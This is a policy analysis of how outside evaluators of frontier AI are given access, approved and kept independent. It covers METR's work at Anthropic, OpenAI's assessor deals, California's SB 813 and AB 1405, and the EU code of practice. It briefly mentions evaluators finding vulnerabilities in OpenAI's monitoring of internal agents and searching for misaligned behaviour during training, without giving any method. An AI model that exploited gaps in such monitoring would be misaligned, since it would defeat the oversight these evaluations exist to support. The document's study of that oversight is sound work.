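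Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a different objection in its title. An evaluator might have a desk, a laptop and helpful colleagues and still learn nothing that anyone else can use. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face similarly argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. At Anthropic, access did produce evidence. For example, the scores of unreleased models made a lasting change in the rate of progress look more likely than a single jump. But much of the evidence stayed inside the company.

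### Checking the arrangement against the evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to supply some of the missing standards. Its AEF-1 standard covers evaluators' working conditions, such as their independence and access, so two organisations could both follow it while using tests of very different quality. Early adopters include METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. As its example of METR's adoption, the forum cites the same report in which METR admitted its high bar for contesting redactions, which suggests that evaluators can work under good terms and still face much of the pressure.

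The forum's September letter sets out five minimum conditions for embedding. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and employees of METR and SecureBio.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| The evaluator is independent, keeps editorial control and takes no payment that depends on its findings | Largely met: METR took no money and controlled its methods and conclusions, but it accepted free tokens |
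| The company embeds several evaluators with different expertise, and they can disagree in public | Partly met: Anthropic is working with three organisations, but METR carried out this assessment alone |
| Terms and findings are public, evaluators can speak directly to the board, and the company has limited time to redact and may do so only to protect a few critical interests | Not met on redactions in November, because Anthropic could remove anything non-public; the October terms are closer |
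| The evaluator has protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Partly met: METR has other funders, but Anthropic controls its access |
| Access equals that of highly privileged employees | Not met for the assessment, since Anthropic could refuse requests; roughly what the October terms promise |

The letter also calls for a time limit on redaction, so that a company can't hold up a report indefinitely. It does not call on companies to release the redacted material later, though that would be useful. Estimates of algorithmic progress will probably lose much of their commercial value as methods change. If Anthropic released them after a year or two, other researchers could check whether METR had interpreted them well and use the answer to decide how much to trust its next report.

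Accenture fits the first condition less well than METR does. The letter excludes evaluators that have other significant commercial business with the developer, and Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic and Accenture also each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. A joint investment this large gives Accenture a strong interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic, even if neither pays the other $1 billion.

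Some of the letter's signatories also have an interest, because they run or work for organisations that companies might embed. But AI Evaluator Forum describes embedding as a complement to greater public transparency and broader access for independent researchers, not a replacement for them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. METR intends to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It will set its own priorities within that run. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents again. In an earlier three-week exercise, staff from METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI says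 it has fixed those affecting systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the help, but a contractor who works for the company's researchers does not provide much of a check on them.

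Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but it may not ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, as METR can at Anthropic.

Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from having a careless remark reported as fact. But if an employee tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning about a model, no document records it, and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo cannot report what the employee said. It can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. Frank conversation is one of the main advantages of working inside a company,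 and this rule gives OpenAI considerable control over what Apollo can publish from it.

People disagree about whether these agreements fulfil Altman's promise of 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI presents them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but argues that they do not meet Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI says assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

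He seems to be right about the pledge. An employee can come across a problem that nobody had thought to investigate, while an assessor who receives material for an agreed question is much less likely to. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may widen access later. The contrast with Anthropic is also smaller in practice than on paper. METR's November assessment had a defined question and a fixed end, and Anthropic could turn down requests. That arrangement is closer to OpenAI's agreements than to what either company promised in September.

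### What the White House Accord leaves open

The Accord asks developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work. An independent board committee is supposed to oversee the findings and the company's response. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells accredited assurance services and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. METR's unpaid assessment, Accenture's partnership and Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers could all plausibly count towards the same commitment.

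Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then reports favourably on them. Another evaluator might agree to a narrow scope that leaves out the main risks, and customers might take its report as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, and independent review of the work's quality, with accreditation where appropriate. These measures would still let each developer choose its own evaluator, and they would not by themselves change who pays. Other reformers would change that through a common fund.

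## California's SB 813: state approval of evaluation organisations

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, lets a state agency approve independent verification organisations (IVOs), private evaluators that check AI systems against stated criteria. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, each developer decides whether its own assessor is qualified. No company has to use an IVO, and the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules.

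### Why supporters want approved evaluators

The advocacy group Fathom promotes the IVO idea and proposed the California law. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill's January version, lists Fathom as its source.

In the model Fathom favours, a public authority sets the standard and licenses private organisations to check whether companies meet it. The organisations compete and can improve their methods without waiting for a new law. If an organisation's work proves unreliable, the authority can revoke its licence. Fathom gave these features as its reasons for supporting the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill based on the same idea.

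Supporters also argue that buyers need help choosing an outside evaluator, because today they have little to go on except reputation and personal contacts. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, says he would build an accreditation system before anything else because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN adds that people will always suspect bias when a company pays for its own audit, so someone has to oversee the auditors.

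Fathom cites financial auditing and product safety as precedents. Both fields developed shared standards and professional oversight over decades, usually after a crisis. Fathom would like the AI field to do this before a disaster forces it to. It accepts that the comparison is imperfect. A developer can change a chatbot overnight, while a toaster that passes a safety test will work the same way next week.

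### What the law requires

The text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes the state's Government Operations Agency responsible for approving IVOs. An applicant has to describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use, with enough documentation for the agency to check its claims. When the agency writes its criteria, it must at least consider whether an organisation:

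- can assess the risks of an AI system in operation
- has staff with enough technical expertise
- manages its conflicts of interest
- is independent of the companies it assesses, which cannot run it or control its conclusions.

The law allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

The agency also has to write procedures for suspending or ending an approval. These must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and weak cybersecurity. They must also cover any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence.

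Working groups will advise on the standards and criteria. They must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer groups and trade unions have no guaranteed place, although the agency can consult them. The engineers' knowledge will be useful, but including them means AI companies will help decide who is fit to evaluate those companies.

SB 813 deals mainly with one of the six functions of evaluation, checking the evaluators, and leaves most of the others to the IVO and its client. The IVO proposes its own tests, and the client decides whether to hire it and how much access to give. Each year an IVO must report on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding, but it doesn't have to publish what it found about any AI system. SB 813 also doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, so two IVOs could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

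The definitions also leave it unclear who can register as an IVO. An IVO has to be an "AI auditor", which the law defines as someone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An organisation that only measures whether models can break into computers might not qualify, although under another clause an IVO doesn't have to do compliance audits to register. The agency will probably have to settle this in its criteria.

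### A weaker incentive than the original bill

The 2025 version of the bill would have given companies a much stronger reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have approved private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise.

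A later version of the bill, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards. The minimum standards covered compliance with California law, and the advanced standards were for systems that did substantially better. The final law has no commission and no presumption of reasonable care. The Senate gave it final approval by 37 votes to 0.

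Suppose a customer sues Alder, the invented company from earlier, because its model gave dangerous advice. Under the 2025 bill, Alder could have produced a certificate, and the customer would have had to overcome the presumption in Alder's favour. Under the final law, an audit that followed a standard the agency identified is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. This is better for the customer, because a careless company can no longer gain that presumption from a lenient certifier. It also gives Alder less reason to pay for an audit.

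### A register of auditors

The governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. SB 813 uses that term for an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors will pay an annual fee, show a registration number in their advertising and sign a statement that each audit followed the law. The public can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

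These auditors must register, but registration does not show that they are competent. IVO approval is optional and is meant to show this, so a buyer who confuses the two could mistake a registration number for evidence of competence.

An earlier version of AB 1405 had a stronger independence rule, which would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apparently apply for a job with a company days after signing a favourable report on it.

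### What other states compel

Connecticut and Illinois passed their own laws earlier in 2026. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Connecticut law as HB 5222 and describe a pilot in which the state can select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own standards of risk and harm. A company that passes can obtain "evidentiary support" for civil cases, though it is unclear how much weight courts will give it.

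| Law | What it compels | Who approves the evaluators | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The state must write criteria for IVOs; no company has to hire one | Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register before selling covered audits | The same agency keeps the register | 1 January 2029 |
| Connecticut pilot | No company has to take part | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | Passed in May 2026 |
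| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year | No named authority; auditors must be competent and financially independent | 2028 |

California will approve auditors without requiring anyone to buy an audit. Illinois does require developers to buy audits, but it has no system for approving auditors, so the two laws could help each other if auditors in Illinois use California's approval as evidence of competence.

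Elsewhere, Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would create a voluntary licence.

### Three federal proposals

Congress has not yet passed a law of this kind. The most detailed plan for IVOs is the July version of the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, including Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who led work on the bill.

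The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have required the largest developers to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. It applied to companies that had made more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The process was quite strict:

1. The developer gives the IVO prompt access to the records, staff and systems that it reasonably needs.
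2. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold it back.
3. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any weaknesses. The IVO then has 7 days to judge whether the plan is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. Officials who think a redaction is too broad can ask the department to review it.
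5. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company.

The bill defined a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer's safeguards would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed the risk of a catastrophe. This is difficult to calculate, and two competent evaluators could easily disagree about the result.

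An IVO would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives evaluators a reason to be thorough, but disasters are too rare to reveal which evaluators are careless. If an IVO overlooks a fault that gives a model a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is about a 90% chance that the fault will cause no catastrophe in the next ten years. The department's power to order a repeat assessment would probably expose more bad work than waiting for accidents.

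The July bill also protected IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. An injured person would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, and nobody could sue an IVO over damage to property alone. Fathom argues that fear of unlimited liability keeps evaluators out of the field, so some protection makes sense. But with this much protection, a merely careless IVO would have little to fear except losing its licence.

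Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally supporting the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two proposals from other members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up an evaluation system, and would let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would do the testing | Main difference |
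|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Private IVOs | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Private IVOs | A model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before release or internal use |

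Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would work for the government, so there would be no need to decide which private evaluators to approve. The act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It is the only one with support from both parties, although Maloy is so far its only Republican backer.

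None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a big change from July, when *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* reported that the Act would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI. California and Illinois can therefore expect to keep their systems even if Congress acts.

The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Developers will probably choose their auditors long before California or Congress has decided who is qualified.

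### Whom the evaluations would serve

Kalkar and colleagues support IVOs but think lawmakers are designing them too narrowly. Most of the attention goes to a few frontier developers and the risk that their models will cause a catastrophe. Hospitals, schools and employers that use those models need different evidence, such as whether a tool is reliable in their setting and how it affects staff and customers. In one survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function.

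They would have lawmakers decide which uses need an outside check, based on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be. A company might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening might need an IVO's assessment. The result would apply only to the version and use the IVO assessed. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so many evaluations would soon need repeating.

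Organisations that use AI often can't supply the evidence an evaluator needs, because the developer holds it. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system, and failed to give the state's auditors complete and timely data when they asked for it. Kalkar and colleagues want developers to have a legal duty to share such information with IVOs that assess products built on their models.

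Their criticism fits Illinois and the federal bills better than it fits California, because SB 813 covers AI systems of all kinds and does not mention catastrophic risk. There is also a reasonable case for starting with catastrophes. A bank that buys an unreliable chatbot bears some of the losses and can hire its own evaluator, whereas the victims of a weapon made with AI's help had no say in whether anyone used the model. A job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects had no say either, which suggests giving priority to harms that fall on outsiders, whether or not they are catastrophic.

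Kalkar and Chowdhury work for Humane Intelligence, which helps businesses test the AI products they use. A wider role for IVOs would probably bring such firms more work.

### Rules for approval, access and reporting

Kalkar and colleagues also propose many of the details that SB 813 leaves open. Under their plan, the body that approves IVOs would not do evaluations itself. At first it would check that applicants had technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field and sound working procedures. It would require validated methods only once researchers had established some. A small firm might need only written protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations, and several specialists could work together under one lead organisation. An IVO could not sell a company advice on fixing problems that the IVO had found there.

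After granting approval, the body would inspect a selection of completed evaluations, some chosen at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had made a credible complaint. An IVO that had reached an unsupported conclusion would have to do more work at its own expense, and it could lose its approval for serious or repeated failures. A separate fund administrator would choose and pay the evaluators.

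Disputes over access would go to an arbitrator. Suppose the invented evaluator Beacon is checking how well Alder's model summarises patients' notes in a hospital. Before testing starts, Beacon writes a plan listing the evidence it needs, including Alder's records of past mistakes with medical text. The approving body agrees that the request is proportionate. Alder objects that the records contain other customers' data and offers a summary. If Beacon considers the summary inadequate, the arbitrator makes a binding decision. If the records do not exist, Beacon can conclude that it lacks the evidence to judge the system. Kalkar and colleagues want this to be a valid result, because otherwise a company could pass an evaluation by withholding information.

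A panel of other IVOs would handle disputes about the findings themselves. Different readers would then receive different amounts of detail:

| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| The company and the approving body | The full report, including confidential material |
| Regulators and courts | The full report if the company has to correct something |
| Arbitrators and review panels | The parts relevant to the dispute |
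| A developer and a customer whose systems the IVO assessed together | Findings about their own system, without the other's secrets |
| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous patterns from many evaluations |
| The public | A statement of the scope, overall result and limitations, plus the anonymous patterns |

The hospital would learn how well the model summarises its notes without seeing Alder's training methods. This confidentiality is a sensible way to persuade companies to share information, but it gives the public little way to check an evaluator's work. Cotra's argument for publishing as much evidence as possible would apply here too. The July FRONTIER Act would have been more open, since the public would have seen all of the report except the redactions.

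### A small and closely connected profession

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that if lawmakers design an evaluation system badly, it could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

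CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still very hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. State approval could increase trust in the results without making them more accurate.

Kalkar and colleagues also report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff and contractors of frontier companies. They quote CDT's researchers, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and feared an intellectual "monoculture". METR has acknowledged that its own staff have such ties. Evaluators who share the companies' ideas about which risks matter may miss other problems, even if nobody has a financial interest in the outcome.

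California's AB 1405 might help with this. It requires auditors to turn down an audit if money, a job or any other tie could reasonably be expected to make them less objective. The agency could interpret this to include close friendships, but a strict interpretation might exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

Supporters reply, plausibly, that formal approval could enlarge the pool of evaluators. Large companies now tend to turn to one of a few well-known evaluators, and an official list would help them find others. Fathom also points out that the necessary skills are divided between professional auditors, who understand independence and evidence, and technical researchers, who understand how AI fails. A recognised profession could attract both. AB 1405 may make this easier by exempting licensed accountants from some of its requirements because another state board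 already regulates them.

These arguments will remain untested for some time because no approved organisation has a record to judge. California has not written its criteria, and there is no sign that Connecticut has chosen any of its five IVOs. If California's agency takes all the time it is allowed, the first annual report from an approved IVO cannot appear before 2029.

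## The EU code of practice: outside evaluation as a regulatory duty

Developers that have signed the EU code of practice must look for an outside evaluator before they release a powerful new model, which California does not require. But no EU body approves evaluators yet.

The code explains how companies can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could seriously harm, for example, public health or security across the EU. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks, but the Act does not specify who does the testing. The code's chapter on safety and security, published on 10 July 2025, adds the duty to involve outside evaluators. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules through its AI Office.

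### When a developer needs an outside evaluator

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and another if it has reason to believe that the first no longer holds. The assessment covers at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, large-scale hacking, and harmful manipulation. The developer runs its own tests and must also have qualified outsiders test the model, unless one of two exemptions applies:

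1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that counts as a safe reference.
2. The developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

To use the first exemption, the developer must foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm. The model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier, releases a small, cheap version of a model that outsiders have already tested. If it solves 40% of a set of hacking exercises and the original solved 55%, Alder can probably skip the outside evaluation for hacking, but it would need one for a new flagship that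 solves 70%.

This is a sensible way to save scarce evaluators for the most capable models. One weakness is that Alder makes the comparison itself. Another is that a model no outsider ever tested can serve as a reference if it was on the market before the code came out and nothing else suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The second weakness matters less over time, because new frontier models are much more capable than anything from early 2025.

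A bigger gap concerns models that a company keeps for its own staff. The code calls for lighter tests throughout development but requires the full assessment only when a model goes on the market or changes significantly afterwards. A model that Alder used only to speed up its own research would apparently never need an outside evaluator.

### What the evaluator receives

The code's terms on access are generous. Where appropriate, the developer must let evaluators see the model's internal calculations and written-out reasoning, and give them the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also supply enough computing power, engineering help, and relevant information such as training data and earlier test results. The code suggests at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most evaluations, whereas Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

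The developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's questions and the model's answers without permission. If companies obey this rule, it solves a problem for AILuminate and PeerBench, whose secret questions pass through the developers' servers.

Words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" qualify most of these terms. Charnock and colleagues object that the code does not explain what appropriate access means in practice, and their three access levels would help define it. Without a definition, Alder could refuse access to the model's internals on security grounds, and the evaluator would have no arbitrator to appeal to. The AI Office might still learn of the refusal, because Alder must report to the office on the access it gave, or have the evaluator do so.

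The duty continues after release. Unless the model qualifies for the first exemption, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, including one with minimal safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing them and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. It cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. These rules provide the "safe harbor" that speakers at the 2024 Stanford workshop wanted, but only to researchers the developer has accepted. The code sets no similar time limit for findings from evaluations done before release.

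The AI Office receives the developer's full report, with any available reports from outside evaluators. The public gets a summary at most, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

### What signing the code does

Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer can show that it complies with the Act in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission confirmed the code as an official compliance tool in August 2025. Companies that signed could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

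The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Chinese developers had not signed either. The Act still applies to non-signatories that offer their models in the EU, but they have no specific duty to look for an outside evaluator.

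The code's list of objectives warns that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Brundage and colleagues describe the legal protection more strongly, writing that a company that signs and follows the code gains a "presumption of conformity". A signatory that skipped the outside evaluation without a valid exemption would break the code, and would presumably have to convince the AI Office that it had met the Act's requirements some other way. The duty is therefore weaker than the one in Illinois, where a statute will require large developers to have an audit.

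### The Commission's own power to test models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use its powers to restrict the sale of general-purpose models and to evaluate them itself, rather than rely on evaluators that developers choose. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

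The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, including access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers were doing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. On paper, these powers are much stronger than METR's at Anthropic, where the company could refuse requests.

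The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing. Their role differs from that of the evaluators developers hire under the code, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for a workshop on the hired evaluators expressly excluded the appointed experts.

| | Evaluator under the code | Expert appointed by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The Commission |
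| Access | Whatever is adequate for the test | Up to everything an employee has |
| Independence | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and freedom from its control | The Commission considers ties to any AI developer, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months |
| Who receives the findings | The developer, which passes any available report to the AI Office | The Commission |
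| The regulator's job | To supervise: it judges whether the evaluator was qualified and independent | To evaluate: it decides what to test and answers for the result |

If the Commission evaluates models itself, it can reach its own view of them, but it needs skilled people and can examine only a few models thoroughly. Supervising outside evaluators lets it cover many more, though it then has to depend on tests that others designed. Doing both helps if the AI Office repeats a sample of outside evaluations to see which evaluators do careful work. It could also create a conflict of interest, because an office that has endorsed an evaluator may be slow to look for evidence that the evaluator missed something. The first draft of the code mixed the two roles by listing the AI Office among those who could test models before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing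 for large scale models*.

The rule on recent contracts could exclude many of the people who know frontier models best, since they gained that knowledge by working with developers. The Commission only has to take such contracts into account, so it can still appoint someone who has them. It may pick experts through an open call, from a standing list, or directly from the scientific panel that advises it on the Act.

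So far the AI Office has mainly asked developers for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered about their summer hacking incidents insufficient.

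As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and was reportedly preparing formal investigations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers incidents during testing, because it exempts research. There is no public sign that the Commission has used its new power to test a model or appoint an expert.

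### Deciding who is qualified

The code requires evaluators to have expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience evaluating models, and good information security. They must also agree to protect commercial secrets. The code does not specify how much expertise is enough, or how much money from a developer would make an evaluator financially dependent.

The AI Office has proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and on their freedom from the developer's financial, managerial and operational influence. It presented the proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office selected 20 organisations with a record in evaluation or AI governance for the workshop, and experts from 19 took part.

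Participants liked much of the proposal but had questions and concerns. They asked for clarification of the scoring and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The Commission's summary does not set out their disagreements in detail, but an example shows why financial independence would be difficult to score. Suppose the invented evaluator Beacon earns 40% of its income from Alder, while a large consulting firm earns 1% of its income from evaluating Alder's model and another 5% from helping Alder's customers install it. Beacon would suffer more if Alder left, but the consulting firm has a business reason to want Alder's model to succeed. A score based only on the share of income from the developer would not reflect that interest.

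A score can reflect such differences of degree, which a pass or fail would hide. But someone still has to decide whether excellent technical skill can make up for weak independence. If the AI Office adds the two scores, a highly skilled team that depends on one client could outrank a competent team with no ties.

The office published a report on the workshop on 21 October, describing its views as provisional. There is still no official list of qualified evaluators. Another European Commission *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations, the kind of arrangement METR has at Anthropic.

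### A proposed taskforce for evaluation standards

Even a skilled and independent evaluator can use a bad test. Before the code existed, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, proposed a body of independent researchers to set standards for the tests and keep them up to date. ("GPAI" is short for general-purpose AI.) Its standards would have four aims:

| Aim | What it means | Example |
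|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is correct for the test as the evaluator ran it | One model's score on the science test GPQA varied over ten runs, so evaluators should set a minimum number of runs |
| External validity | The result is a good guide to what happens outside the test | Meta tested whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests, but users could cheaply remove its safeguards by retraining it |
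| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results | An evaluator securely shares its data and code, and records the hardware and software it used |
| Portability | Different organisations can easily run the test on their own systems | Inspect, the UK institute's software, lets one group run another group's test with little extra engineering |

A test can meet some of these aims and fail badly on others. For example, anyone who carefully repeated Meta's test could have got the same result and missed the same danger. The aims can also conflict. Sharing test questions makes a result easier to reproduce, but the questions may then leak into training data. Paskov and colleagues recommend sharing questions securely, and accept that some useful evaluations will not be reproducible at all.

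The taskforce would have three main jobs. It would keep a list of systemic risks and describe experiments that could show that a model poses each one. It would publish revised standards regularly, perhaps every year. It would also approve outside evaluators, review their fitness and audit completed evaluations, including those by the AI Office, so it would be a check on the regulator as well as on companies.

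Paskov and colleagues suggest two possible hosts for a body that approves evaluators: the scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI developers, and the Act's advisory forum, which can include people from industry and has permanent members from European standards bodies. The panel looks like the better choice because developers have no seat on it. It is also fairly large, with 60 places for experts according to the European Commission (2025).

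Paskov and colleagues warn that their proposed taskforce might struggle to recruit experts who can earn far more at AI companies. Slow procedures could leave its standards out of date, and it could fall under the influence of the companies it affects. Extra paperwork might discourage new evaluators when there are already too few, or stop existing ones from trying better methods. Official standards could also make people think the risks of AI are under control, even though it is hard to tell whether the standards work. Paskov and colleagues therefore also suggest other approaches, such as shared testing infrastructure, rewards for people who find flaws, and a requirement that companies share more information.

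#### What exists instead

No body with all these powers exists in the EU today. The code does require evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, with definitions very close to the proposal's. It does not require portability, but it encourages companies to share methods and infrastructure.

Several groups do part of the taskforce's work. The scientific panel can help develop ways to evaluate models. The AI Office's Network of Evaluators brings together research institutions, companies and public bodies to improve methods, according to the European Commission. The international network of government institutes has published technical guidance for outside evaluators. None of these groups approves evaluators or audits their work.

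There is also a Signatory Taskforce, a forum for companies that have signed the code. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about models in real use could complement tests done before release, according to the CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

### Whether a mandate creates enough evaluators

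The most disputed question during the code's drafting was whether to require outside evaluation. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), written for the think tank interface, argued that outside evaluation should be the default. Few people will found an evaluation company or train for the work if developers can stop buying whenever they like. A legal duty gives them confidence that there will be customers, and the resulting competition should lower prices.

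Soder and Oueslati point out that the EU requires outside assessment of products as ordinary as syringes and boilers. It also requires yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms, even though that field was new too. They think the cost of outside evaluation would be tiny for companies that spend millions or billions on training AI models. Small firms that build products on these models would benefit most because, unlike a carmaker, they lack the bargaining power to demand evidence from a large supplier. Soder also co-wrote the taskforce proposal. She and Oueslati wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, and they wanted governments to help fund new ones.

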